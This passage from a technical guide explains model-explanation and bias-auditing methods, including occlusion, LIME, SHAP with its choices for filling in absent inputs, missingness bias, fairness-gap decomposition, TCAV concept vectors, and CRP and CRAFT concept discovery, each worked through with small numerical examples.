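An auditor can also explain a decision by changing the input and running the network again, without using backward rules. These methods need only the model's outputs, so they also apply to decision trees, models behind a commercial interface, and yes/no decisions that have no useful gradient. They usually require more runs of the model, and the auditor has to choose what replaces the removed part of the input.

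### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one input at a time and records how far the score falls:

O_i(x) = f(x) − f(x without input i)

Software covers one patch of a photograph at a time with a grey or black square, or deletes one word of a text at a time. With n patches or words, this takes n + 1 runs of the model.

In the small X-ray network, let 0 mean that a feature is absent. At the input (1,1), removing the lesion leaves the score at 2, while removing the tag lowers it to 1, so the attribution is (0,1). These values sum to 1, although the score is 2.

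Occlusion misses cues that are redundant with each other. Suppose one hospital's X-rays carry two marks and a network outputs 1 if either is present. Removing one mark leaves the other, so the output stays at 1 and each mark gets an attribution of 0, even though only the marks influenced the output. A biography with "she" in one sentence and "her" in the next poses the same problem. An auditor can delete both words together, but must first guess that they are redundant.

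### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, removes inputs in many random combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or "superpixels" (patches of similar neighbouring pixels). Each part can be on or off.
2. Make N copies of the input with random parts switched off, and run the model on each copy.
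3. Give each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. Fit a linear formula g to the outputs by minimising Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))², with non-zero coefficients for at most K parts. Those coefficients are the attribution.

The small network has only four on/off versions of its input, so no sampling is necessary. If all four have equal weight, the best fit is

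g = 0.25 + 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2

For (1,1) this formula gives 2.25, while the network outputs 2, because a linear formula cannot reproduce the saturation. The coefficients also depend on how the copies are weighted. If each removal divides a copy's weight by four, the coefficients become 0.2 and 1.2, and as the weight concentrates further on the nearest copies, the coefficients approach occlusion's values of 0 and 1. The auditor has to choose σ, and nothing in the model determines the right value.

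Random sampling is another source of variation. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to it, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the sampling introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook. Repeating the explanation with fresh samples is an easy way to check for this, but it takes time. In 2016, LIME took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest using 5,000 samples, and about 10 minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception image network.

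LIME's best-known success concerns a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism". Its 94% accuracy on messages held back from training gave no reason to suspect a problem, but when Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain one of its predictions, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Deleting the message headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then used the names of frequent posters.

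The cue was a word, however, and LIME tests text by removing words. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the presence or absence of superpixels can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". For the same reason, LIME probably wouldn't reveal that a model relied on the overall brightness of images from one hospital's scanner.

### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing the earnings of a team among its members. Applied to a model, the inputs are the team and the score is what they earn:

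φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S are present. If the inputs are added one at a time in a random order, the first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S are added before i, so φ_i is the average change in the score when i is added.

Two inputs have two possible orders. In the small network, these are the two step-by-step paths mentioned under integrated gradients. Putting the lesion first gives (1,1) and putting the tag first gives (0,2), so the averages are 0.5 for the lesion and 1.5 for the tag. In the network with two redundant hospital marks, averaging gives each mark 0.5, which is credit that occlusion missed.

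Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, considered all explanations that express a score as a constant plus one number for each input that is present. They showed that Shapley values are the only such explanation with three properties:

- Local accuracy: the constant and the attributions add up to the model's score.
- Missingness: an input that is absent gets 0.
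- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input's contribution grows or stays the same, whatever other inputs are present, its attribution does not fall.

LIME's usual weights don't guarantee these properties. The equally weighted fit above misses the score by 0.25, and its coefficients match the Shapley values only because there are two inputs. But the theorem is a weaker reason to use Shapley values than it may seem, because it takes v as given. Sarpong and Commey cite a catalogue of four "Shapley values for model explanation", which differ in how they define the score of an incomplete input.

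### How SHAP keeps the cost down

An exact calculation requires the score for every subset of the inputs, and n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets. That makes 4 for the small network and more than a billion for a credit model with 30 inputs. If the software fills in absent inputs with values from real records, it must also repeat each calculation for every record it draws on. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a family of shortcuts:

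- Kernel SHAP works on any model. It samples subsets and fits a linear formula as LIME does, but gives a subset with k of the n inputs present the weight (n − 1) / [C(n,k)·k·(n − k)], where C(n,k) is the number of subsets of that size. With four inputs, subsets of one or three get 0.25 each and subsets of two get 0.125. The empty and full sets get infinite weight, which forces the formula to match the model exactly there. With these weights the coefficients are the Shapley values, apart from sampling error.
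- Linear SHAP multiplies each coefficient of a linear model by the difference between the input's value and its average. This is almost free, but it assumes that the inputs are independent.
- Deep SHAP computes values for small components of a neural network and combines them in a backward pass, much as relevance propagation does. It is fast, but it treats the inputs as independent and the network as linear.
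- A version for decision trees gets exact values in polynomial time by counting how many subsets reach each node, as Bennetot, Donadello and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical guide on Explainable AI Techniques*, explain. According to *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), the only earlier method for explaining single predictions of trees violated consistency, so a model could come to rely more on an input while the input's attribution fell.

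### One decision, many answers

The following table collects the answers for the small network and the input (1,1). Grad-CAM is missing because the network has no feature maps.

| Method | Lesion | Tag | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | How fast does the score change if this input rises slightly? |
| Gradient times input; relevance propagation, 0 rule | 0 | 0 | What would this input contribute if the present slopes held all the way down to zero? |
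| SmoothGrad, noise 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.36 | How fast does the score change, on average, in the neighbourhood? |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1 | 2 | No question about the function alone, since the answer depends on the wiring |
| Relevance propagation, gamma rule, γ = 1 | 0.60 | 1.20 | How does the score divide, layer by layer, if positive contributions count for more? |
| Relevance propagation, positive-only rule | 0.67 | 1.33 | How does it divide if negative contributions do not count? |
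| Integrated gradients from (0,0) | 0.67 | 1.33 | How much does this input add while both inputs fade in together? |
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 | How far does the score fall if this input alone disappears? |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.5 | 1.5 | What is this input's coefficient in the best linear fit to all four versions? |
| LIME, weight divided by 4 per removal | 0.2 | 1.2 | The same, if versions close to the original count for more |
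| Shapley values | 0.5 | 1.5 | How much does this input add, averaged over all orders of arrival? |

Every method that gives any credit gives more to the tag than to the lesion, so most of these methods would point an auditor to the tag. They differ in how much credit they give the lesion. Occlusion shows whether the result would have been the same without the tag, which is probably what a patient would ask. Much of the difference between methods disappears if the auditor explains the diagnosis instead of the score. With 1 for disease and 0 for healthy, occlusion, Shapley values and the equally weighted fit all give (0,1), because the tag alone determines which side of the threshold the patient's score is on.

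### How to fill in an absent input

Using 0 for "absent" worked in the small network because both inputs record whether something is present. Most inputs have no value that means "absent". For example, a person whose race is coded 0 belongs to a different group from a person coded 1. SHAP software therefore usually replaces an absent input with values from other people's records and averages the resulting scores. When diagnosing bias, the most important choice is which records to use.

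Conditional filling-in uses only records that agree with the inputs already known. Independent filling-in, which the literature also calls interventional or marginal, uses all records regardless. If x_S stands for the known inputs and X for a random record, the two definitions are

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]
independent: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Take a model that outputs x1, a binary code for postcode, and ignores x2, a binary code for race. Both are 0 for half the population and 1 for the other half, and they always agree. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, worked through this case with unnamed inputs. For a person with the input (1,1), the scores are:

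| Known inputs | Conditional | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Postcode | 1 | 1 |
| Race | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The only difference is in the third row. Knowing that this person's race is 1 implies that the postcode is also 1, so the conditional score is 1. Independent filling-in draws the postcode from the whole population, so its score is 0.5. With conditional filling-in, race and postcode each add 0.5 if added first and 0 if added second. Averaging over the two orders gives each of them 0.25. With independent filling-in, postcode gets 0.5 and race gets 0.

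*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) named the two camps. Those who want explanations to be true to the model consider it an error to credit race here, since the model would give the same output whatever value was entered for race. Janzing and colleagues support this with a causal argument. The numbers fed into a program cause its output, however race and postcode are related in the world. Measuring the effect of one input therefore requires setting it and leaving the rest as they would otherwise be. Conditioning on race also shifts the postcode, so it mixes the postcode's effect into the figure for race. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by conditional filling-in and used independent filling-in as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argue that the independent version is the correct one.

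The other camp objects that independent filling-in runs the model on people who do not exist, such as someone with race 1 and postcode 0 in the example. Training did not fix the model's behaviour there. Consider a second model that agrees with the first on every real person but outputs 2 for that combination. Independent filling-in now shifts all the credit for (1,1) to race, 0.5 against 0 for postcode, although no actual applicant gets a different score. Conditional filling-in gives race and postcode 0.25 each for both models. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland took this side for risk management, arguing that independent filling-in produces implausibly large attributions for highly correlated inputs. They also mention a compromise that uses independent filling-in but restricts it to realistic combinations.

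Experiments have not established which kind of filling-in is better, mainly because the result tends to depend on the test. Janzing and colleagues compared independent and conditional filling-in on linear models and found independent filling-in more accurate, but they defined the correct attribution as the coefficient times the input's deviation from its mean, which is what independent filling-in gives for a linear model. Chen and colleagues trained a model of loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the independent ranking. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because the fitted model had kept some genes and dropped others that were correlated with them. They concluded that the choice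 depends on whether one wants to understand a particular model or the real-world relationships behind the data. An audit of a deployed model normally aims to understand the model.

Proxies complicate this conclusion. Independent filling-in shows that the model uses the postcode, but the score of 0 for race doesn't show that the postcode sorts people by race. Conditional filling-in reveals this association, and can do so even if race is not an input. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received credit because it is correlated with the model's inputs, although the model did not use it. A lender whose models exclude ethnicity, like those Alcarva studied, could add ethnicity to the explanation in the same way.

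Conditional filling-in doesn't show whether the model uses race directly. If a model output x2 (race) and ignored the postcode, each input would also get a credit of 0.25. The difference matters for the remedy, because deleting race from the inputs would change that model but not the postcode model. The credit also depends on how strongly race and postcode are associated. If they agreed for only 90% of people, race would get 0.2 and postcode 0.3 in the postcode model. The credit given to race mostly repeats what a comparison of the groups' average scores would show more simply, and Chen and colleagues note that a correlation analysis can also identify proxies.

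Conditional filling-in also makes a spurious cue harder to distinguish from the real evidence, and the problem grows as the correlation between them gets stronger. In the small X-ray network's training data, 98% of the images with a lesion also carry the tag. Independent filling-in gives the lesion 0.245 and the tag 0.745, so the tag stands out. Conditional filling-in gives them nearly the same score, 0.485 for the lesion and 0.505 for the tag.

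Filling in removed inputs based on the remaining ones also takes more computation, because it requires estimating how the inputs depend on one another. For Chen and colleagues' 1,000 genes, this estimate took six hours on a 2018 laptop. An auditor looking for reliance on a cue should therefore start with independent filling-in, and separately measure how strongly each important input is associated with the protected attribute.

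### Masked inputs and missingness bias

The problem of impossible inputs is worse for images and text. A network processes a black square on an X-ray like any other pattern, not as missing information, and its training data probably contained no such squares. The resulting distortion of the model's outputs is called missingness bias.

Suppose every black square lowers the small network's disease score by an extra 0.3, whatever it covers. Occlusion would then give the lesion 0.3 and the tag 1.3 instead of 0 and 1. A patch of empty background would also get 0.3 and look like evidence of disease.

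In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain et al. (2022) studied the effect in image classifiers. Blacking out pixels shifted predictions towards unrelated classes and interfered with the model's use of the parts still visible. They found that LIME explanations computed with blacked-out pixels were inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones. Transformers can partly avoid this problem by skipping patches of an image instead of blacking them out.

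In March 2026, Sridhar, Xue and Wong published a cheaper remedy, MCal, in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. One of their examples is a classifier of brain scans that correctly detects a tumour in the full image, but switches to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant areas and leave the tumour visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on clean inputs:

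bias = Σ_c p_masked(c) · log[ p_masked(c) / p_clean(c) ]

The result is 0 if masking leaves the class frequencies unchanged, and 0.13 if it reduces the share of "tumour" predictions from 50% to 25%.

MCal leaves the network as it is and adds a correction to its output scores z:

R(z) = W·z + b

Training adjusts W and b so that the corrected scores for a masked input favour the class that the model chose for the clean input. With m classes, W and b contain only m² + m numbers, or 6 for a yes/no diagnosis, and the training has no local optimum worse than the global one. Sridhar and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each proportion of masked features. For four of their eight datasets, the table compares the bias under this correction with the bias under three alternatives: other replacement values, retraining on masked inputs, and an architecture that accepts inputs with missing parts.

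| Data | Unmodified model | Other replacement | Retraining | Architecture | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| Breast cancer records | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |

MCal had the lowest bias on seven of the eight datasets, and retraining had the lowest on the eighth, the brain scans. LIME and SHAP also ranked the important regions of the brain scans better after the correction. These improvements are large for such a small change, but the bias measure only compares overall class frequencies, so a model could predict "tumour" for the right share of masked scans but for the wrong scans. MCal also requires the model's output scores, which some commercial interfaces don't provide, and it can overfit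 when there are many classes.

### Splitting a gap between groups

Attributions that add up to the score can also explain a difference between groups. If each person's attributions add up to that person's score minus a constant, then for each input one can subtract the average attribution in one group from the average in the other:

gap_i = mean of φ_i in group A − mean of φ_i in group B

These differences add up to the gap in the average score. The postcode model gives everyone of race 1 a score of 1 and everyone of race 0 a score of 0, so the gap is 1. Independent filling-in assigns the whole gap to the postcode, while conditional filling-in assigns half to each input.

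*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial in SHAP's documentation, tests the idea on 10,000 simulated loan applicants whose true risk of default does not depend on sex. When the simulation under-reports women's incomes by up to $30,000, the model rates women as riskier, and the split correctly assigns the gap to reported income. In another run, the simulation under-reports both women's job histories and their defaults. These errors push women's scores in opposite directions, so the overall gap is too small to measure, but the split shows both errors. A fairness statistic alone would have missed them, even though individual women would still have received the wrong score.

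Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, derived a similar split by changing what the Shapley formula divides up. They replaced the model's score f(x) with

g(x) = f(x)·(−1)^a / p(a)

where a is the person's protected attribute, 0 or 1, and p(a) is that group's share of the population. Averaged over everyone, the Shapley values of g add up to the difference between the groups' average scores. For this fairness measure, the result for each input is the same as the subtraction above. Their approach also covers equalised odds, which compares people only with others who had the same actual outcome. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) extends the idea by dividing the credit among the values of the protected attribute as well as among inputs.

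Begley and colleagues tested their split on a model that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000. They retrained the model with a penalty for any influence of sex on its output. The contribution of sex fell to zero, while those of marital status and relationship rose. The gap between men and women only fell from 0.193 to 0.184, and the original and retrained models agreed on more than 98% of the test cases. Someone who checked only the attribution for sex would have concluded that the retraining had worked. The total always equals the gap, so checking it would have prevented this mistake, but so would comparing average scores, which gives the same information.

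The split identifies the inputs through which a gap reaches the score, but not where the gap comes from. The tutorial acknowledges that reported income would get the same share of the gap if women really did earn less, in which case correcting the income figures would be the wrong remedy. The split can also attribute the effect of errors in the training labels to the wrong input. When the simulation under-reported women's defaults and the model had access to a shopping score correlated with sex, the split attributed the resulting part of the gap to the shopping score, which contained no error. Adding sex as an input for diagnosis moved that part to sex and left the part due to job history in place. This worked because true risk in the simulation did not depend on sex. With real borrowers, the share assigned to sex could reflect biased records, a genuine difference in risk, or both.

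The split also doesn't account for how the inputs affect one another, as *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) points out. If career breaks shorten women's job histories and so reduce their incomes, the split lists job history and income as two separate contributions. It also doesn't establish whether either is a legitimate basis for refusing a loan. Begley and colleagues suggest comparing an input's share of the gap with its contribution to accuracy. In their income model, marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other input and was also a major source of the gap, so the comparison shows a trade-off between accuracy and a smaller gap but doesn't resolve it.

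These methods require running the model on altered inputs. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover, 2022) considers university admissions, where officials take part in the decision and nobody can rerun it. In the paper's example, two course scores are always identical and the decision uses only the first. Changing each score separately would show that the first accounts for the whole disparity. But it is impossible to tell from records of past decisions which score was used, so the paper instead measures how much information about the protected attribute each score shares with the decision. It calls this the score's "potential" contribution, which is the same for both scores.

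## Attributing a decision to concepts inside the network

A heatmap shows where in an image the evidence for a decision lies but not what the network detected there, because an individual pixel has no meaning on its own, unlike income or postcode in a loan decision. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. The heatmaps for three people of very different ages all highlight the eyes, but the network had responded to large irises in a young child, more of the white of the eye in a young adult, and heavy wrinkles in a person over 60.

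Heatmaps are even less informative about cues that overlap the object or fill the whole image. In the CelebA test, a heatmap that highlights a woman's head could come from a network that uses hair colour or from one that uses gender. Blur and colour casts affect every pixel, and Delzer and Bender list colour casts among the simple signals that image networks often rely on. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) created a cue of this kind by brightening 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. For their other cues, they measured how much relevance fell on the affected region, but they could not do this for brightness because it has no location.

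The alternative is to attribute the decision to concepts, such as "striped", "bright" or "female", that the network represents in its hidden activations. Most methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations, which usually combines many units. A vector in that direction is called a concept vector.

### Testing a concept that the auditor suspects

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the best-known method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). It works as follows:

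1. Collect examples of the concept and a set of random examples. They need not come from the training data, and for some concepts Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from a search engine.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in a chosen layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier, known as a probe, that separates the two sets of activations. Its weights form a vector at right angles to the boundary between the sets. Scaled to length 1, this is the concept vector v.
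4. For each image x of the class under study, compute how fast the class score changes as the activations a(x) move in the direction of v:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

5. Report the TCAV score, which is the share of these images for which S(x) is positive.

Here h is the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into the class score. A TCAV score near 1 means the concept almost always raises the class score, and a score of 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

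In the hidden layer of the small X-ray network, a concept's vector can be calculated as the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, instead of by fitting a classifier. The two inputs with a hospital tag have activations (2,0) and (3,1), and the two without have (0,0) and (1,0), so the vector for the tag is (2.5, 0.5) − (0.5, 0) = (2, 0.5). The score is h1 − h2, so its gradient at this layer is always (1,−1), and the sensitivity to the tag, before scaling, is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for the lesion. Both numbers equal the Shapley values. They hold even at the input (1,1), where the gradient for the inputs was (0,0), because the network is linear after the hidden layer and cannot saturate there.

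However, both concepts have a TCAV score of 1, because the score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity. An auditor could not learn from it that the tag matters three times as much as the lesion, so it makes sense to report the average sensitivity too.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with fresh random examples, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer, this test eliminated a vector for "dotted" that had a high score for zebras. But with 500 runs, even a small difference from 0.5 can pass the test. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 would be highly significant. The test also cannot detect a vector that consistently stands for the wrong thing.

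Kim and colleagues found that, in widely used image classifiers, the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" and race was relevant to "ping-pong ball", although the networks had not been trained to predict gender or race. The result for ping-pong balls quantified a link that other researchers had already noticed. This is typical of how TCAV can be used, because the auditor must name the concept and find examples of it before starting the test.

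Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV against a known answer. They trained four networks on pictures with captions, such as the word "cab" under a cab, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed how far each network relied on the picture itself. All four relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but their reliance on it for cucumbers depended on how often the captions had been wrong. The TCAV scores followed this pattern closely, which is encouraging, though a printed word is an unusually distinct concept.

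### Filters, patterns and suppressor variables

The weights of a probe are good for detecting a concept, but they do not necessarily point in the direction in which the concept changes the activations. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) has a two-variable example that makes the difference clear. Applied to two hidden units, it is

a1 = q + n,  a2 = n

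where q is the concept, 1 if present and 0 if not, and n is noise unrelated to it. The best linear detector is a1 − a2, which recovers q exactly, so its weights, also called a filter, are (1,−1). But adding the concept to an image raises a1 by 1 and leaves a2 as it was. The concept's direction is (1,0).

The second unit carries no information about the concept. It gets a weight only because subtracting it removes the noise from the first unit. A variable that improves a prediction without being predictive itself is called a suppressor variable.

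Using the filter as the concept direction can reverse the result of a test. Suppose the class score is a1 + 2·a2, with gradient (1,2). Adding the concept moves the activations along (1,0), which raises the score by 1. The derivative along the filter (1,−1) is 1 − 2 = −1, so the TCAV score would be 0 instead of 1, and the auditor would conclude that the concept counts against the class.

Pahde and colleagues avoid the problem by computing a pattern instead of a filter. For each unit, the pattern is the covariance of its activation a with the concept label t, divided by the label's variance:

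v = cov(a, t) / var(t)

In the example, this is 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second. If the label is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, as in the X-ray example.

To compare the two methods, Pahde and colleagues altered images to make pairs with and without a concept. The difference between a pair's activations gives the concept's true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on all three datasets, the patterns were closer to the true direction than the filters were. The filters remain the better choice for detecting a concept, because they were better at separating images with it from images without it. One dataset consisted of artificial birds whose class depended on a single body part, so the network had to use that part. Patterns gave the most extreme TCAV score possible for all three networks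 tested, while filters did so for only one.

Suppressor variables also affect the interpretation of ordinary attributions. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model uses age to correct the reading. Gradients, relevance propagation, LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values can all assign importance to a variable like age, even though it is unrelated to the disease. Haufe and colleagues conclude that a high attribution for a protected attribute does not necessarily mean that the model uses it for prediction. If the correction is perfect, the output does not vary with age, and deleting age from the inputs would create the dependence on age that the auditor wanted to remove.

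Such an attribution still describes the model accurately, since changing the recorded age alone would change the output. It is misleading only about how age relates to the disease. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that the covariance of each input with the output, a pattern computed for inputs, assigns no importance to a suppressor. But, like conditional filling-in, this measure can assign importance to inputs that the model ignores.

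### Whether a concept vector stands for its concept

Patterns have the same weakness. For example, we can add a third unit, a3 = c, where c indicates grass and q indicates a horse. If half the images show a horse, and grass appears in 98% of those and 2% of the others, the pattern is (1, 0, 0.96), while the best filter is (1, −1, 0). The pattern handles the noise correctly but includes the grass, and the filter does the reverse. If the class score depended only on grass, the pattern would make it look as if horses matter.

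Real filters are worse than this one at ignoring grass. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained ordinary probes on 50 images with a concept and 50 without. For each concept, they then collected 50 images that the probe had wrongly classified as containing it, and trained a second probe to recognise these. The second probe for "horse" was therefore trained without any images of horses. Across 148 concepts, the second probes still detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones.

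Replacing the backgrounds of the test images with random ones lowered the accuracy of ordinary probes from 83% to 55%, and that of patterns from 80% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Cutting out an object and pasting it elsewhere may disturb the network in other ways, so these drops probably overstate the reliance on backgrounds. But pictures generated to match the vector for "car" also contained road and vegetation, which suggests that the background was part of what the probes had learned.

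The most robust probes were trained to match the object's outline, using the same weights at every position in the image. They reached 61% on random backgrounds. Training them requires an outline of the concept in every example, so the method can't be used for gender or brightness, which have no outline.

Features that appear alongside a concept in the example set are a common source of error, and they are often the cue that the auditor wants to separate from the concept. In the X-ray network, the sensitivities are 1.5 for the tag and 0.5 for the lesion when the example set contains equal numbers of all four kinds of image. They are 1.98 and 1.94 when the examples come from the hospital's own records, where the four groups make up 49, 1, 1 and 49% of the images. The two concepts are then almost indistinguishable, or entangled. Whoever collects the examples should try to vary the concept independently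 of the features that usually appear with it.

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) shows how entanglement can produce a false alarm. The researchers trained a network on artificial images in which only triangles could be red. Red, stripes and triangles all had high TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". But the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing a striped triangle, whatever the triangle's colour, so it probably did not use red. The association showed up in the cosine similarity between the vectors for red and triangle, which measures how closely their directions agree. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing this for all pairs of concepts and looking for unexpected similarities.

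Nicolson and colleagues examined concept vectors in a skin cancer classifier. Probes for several medical concepts did little better than chance when the comparison set was random images. Using images in which a doctor had marked the concept as absent improved accuracy, but the vectors for two opposite concepts, regular and irregular blood vessels, then became similar. The researchers suspect this happened because both concepts had the same comparison set, and they considered neither version of the medical vectors fit for interpretation. A vector's meaning therefore depends on the examples without the concept as well as those with it.

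A vector can represent a concept well even if the network does not use that concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that probes can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. Multiplying the vector by the gradient, as TCAV does, addresses this problem, but only to the extent that the vector's direction matches the concept. If the auditor can insert or remove the cue in a set of images, the differences in activation between the versions with and without it give a more reliable direction than any probe.

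### Choosing a layer and repeating the test

Users of TCAV have to choose which layer to examine. Kim and colleagues found that probes could detect colours in every layer but detected objects and people more accurately in later ones. A common choice is the layer where the probe is most accurate. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues advise against relying on accuracy, because concepts are generally easiest to separate in late layers, yet in several late layers of their network the vector for "dog" had no clear effect on the scores for dog breeds.

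Results can also conflict between layers. In one of Nicolson and colleagues' networks, the concept "cross" appeared to raise a class score when tested at one layer and lower it at the next, although probes had an accuracy above 93% in both. For 23% of the concept-class combinations in the artificial images, results from at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the majority. The figure was 14% in a network trained on photographs. In the skin cancer classifier, results from two layers conflicted on whether a ruler in the picture, a possible spurious cue, made a diagnosis of cancer more or less likely. It is sensible to test several layers and treat conflicting results as inconclusive.

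The random examples are another source of variation. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved under mild conditions that the variance of a concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They confirmed this in tests on images, text and tables, one of which used the concept "female" in a network that predicts income. The TCAV score often remained unstable however large N was, because it depends on the sign of each sensitivity, and a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign when the sensitivity is near zero. If half the images in a class have clearly positive sensitivities and another 30% have sensitivities near zero, the score can fall anywhere between 0.5 and 0.8.

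Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the TCAV score over many runs, each with a modest number of random examples. For a stable vector, such as one used to remove a concept from the network, they recommend one large sample and the difference of means, which is also much faster than fitting a classifier. Neither approach helps with entanglement, because a larger sample of images of horses on grass still doesn't separate the horses from the grass.

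### Concept relevance propagation

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), which Achtibat and colleagues introduced before AttnLRP, treats each channel (feature map) of a layer as a possible concept and does not require examples of the concept. It runs layer-wise relevance propagation, but at the chosen layer it sets the relevance of all but the selected channels to zero before continuing towards the input. This produces a heatmap for each channel and a number for that channel's share of the score.

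In the small network at (1,1), the 0 rule gave both inputs a relevance of 0 because the shares from h1 and h2 cancelled out. CRP shows these shares separately, as (1,2) and (−1,−2), which reveals that the network responds to the tag. As before, the result depends on the wiring, and CRP would show nothing at (1,1) in the rewired network.

Channels are unlabelled, so the auditor has to work out what each one represents. CRP's companion method, relevance maximisation, searches a dataset for the images in which a channel contributed most to a given class, and crops them to the relevant part. Achtibat and colleagues prefer this to searching for the highest activations, because a channel can be very active without affecting the decision. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap highlighted the head, but CRP showed that the most relevant concept was a dotted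 texture found mostly on the body.

The auditor doesn't have to suspect anything in advance, because software can rank the channels by relevance. But someone has to look at the images and name what they have in common, and Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the names they chose are subjective. They also picked layers arbitrarily for their illustrations, so the method offers little guidance on which layers to choose.

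When a channel entangles several concepts, its reference images share more than one thing. In one study, a channel responded to an animal on a branch. Tracing its relevance to the layer below led to channels for horizontal wood and for colourful feathers, so the channel encoded the surroundings as well as the animal. Networks may also represent more concepts than they have units by spreading each concept over many units. This is harder to notice than entanglement because no single channel shows the whole concept.

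### Discovering concepts by matrix factorisation

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, look for directions instead of single channels, again without labelled examples. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, describe the calculation. Software takes the images that the network assigned to one class, cuts them into patches, and runs each patch through the network up to a chosen layer. The activations form a matrix A with one row per patch and one column per unit. Non-negative matrix factorisation then finds two smaller matrices, U and W, with no negative entries, that minimise

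½ · ‖A − U·Wᵀ‖²

Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U records how much of each concept a patch contains. If three patches have activations (2,1,0), (0,1,2) and (2,2,2), two concepts are enough to describe them, because the third patch is the sum of the other two. Negative numbers aren't allowed, so concepts can add up but not cancel out, which tends to make them easier to recognise. This also limits the method to layers without negative activations, such as the output of a ReLU.

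As with CRP, the auditor identifies a concept by looking at the patches that contain the most of it. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), CRAFT also splits concepts into sub-concepts, estimates how important each concept is to the decision, and draws a heatmap for it. In one example, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear to clear snow. An ordinary heatmap could have highlighted the astronaut's legs, but not shown what they had to do with a shovel.

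Two features that always occur together in the patches come out as one concept. If (2,2,2) were the only kind of patch in the example, the factorisation could not split it. Small patches help because some show water without a bird. In Waterbirds, Vitry and colleagues reliably found a concept dominated by the background when they used patches about 50 pixels wide and at least ten concepts. They also rank the concepts by how likely each one is to be a bias.

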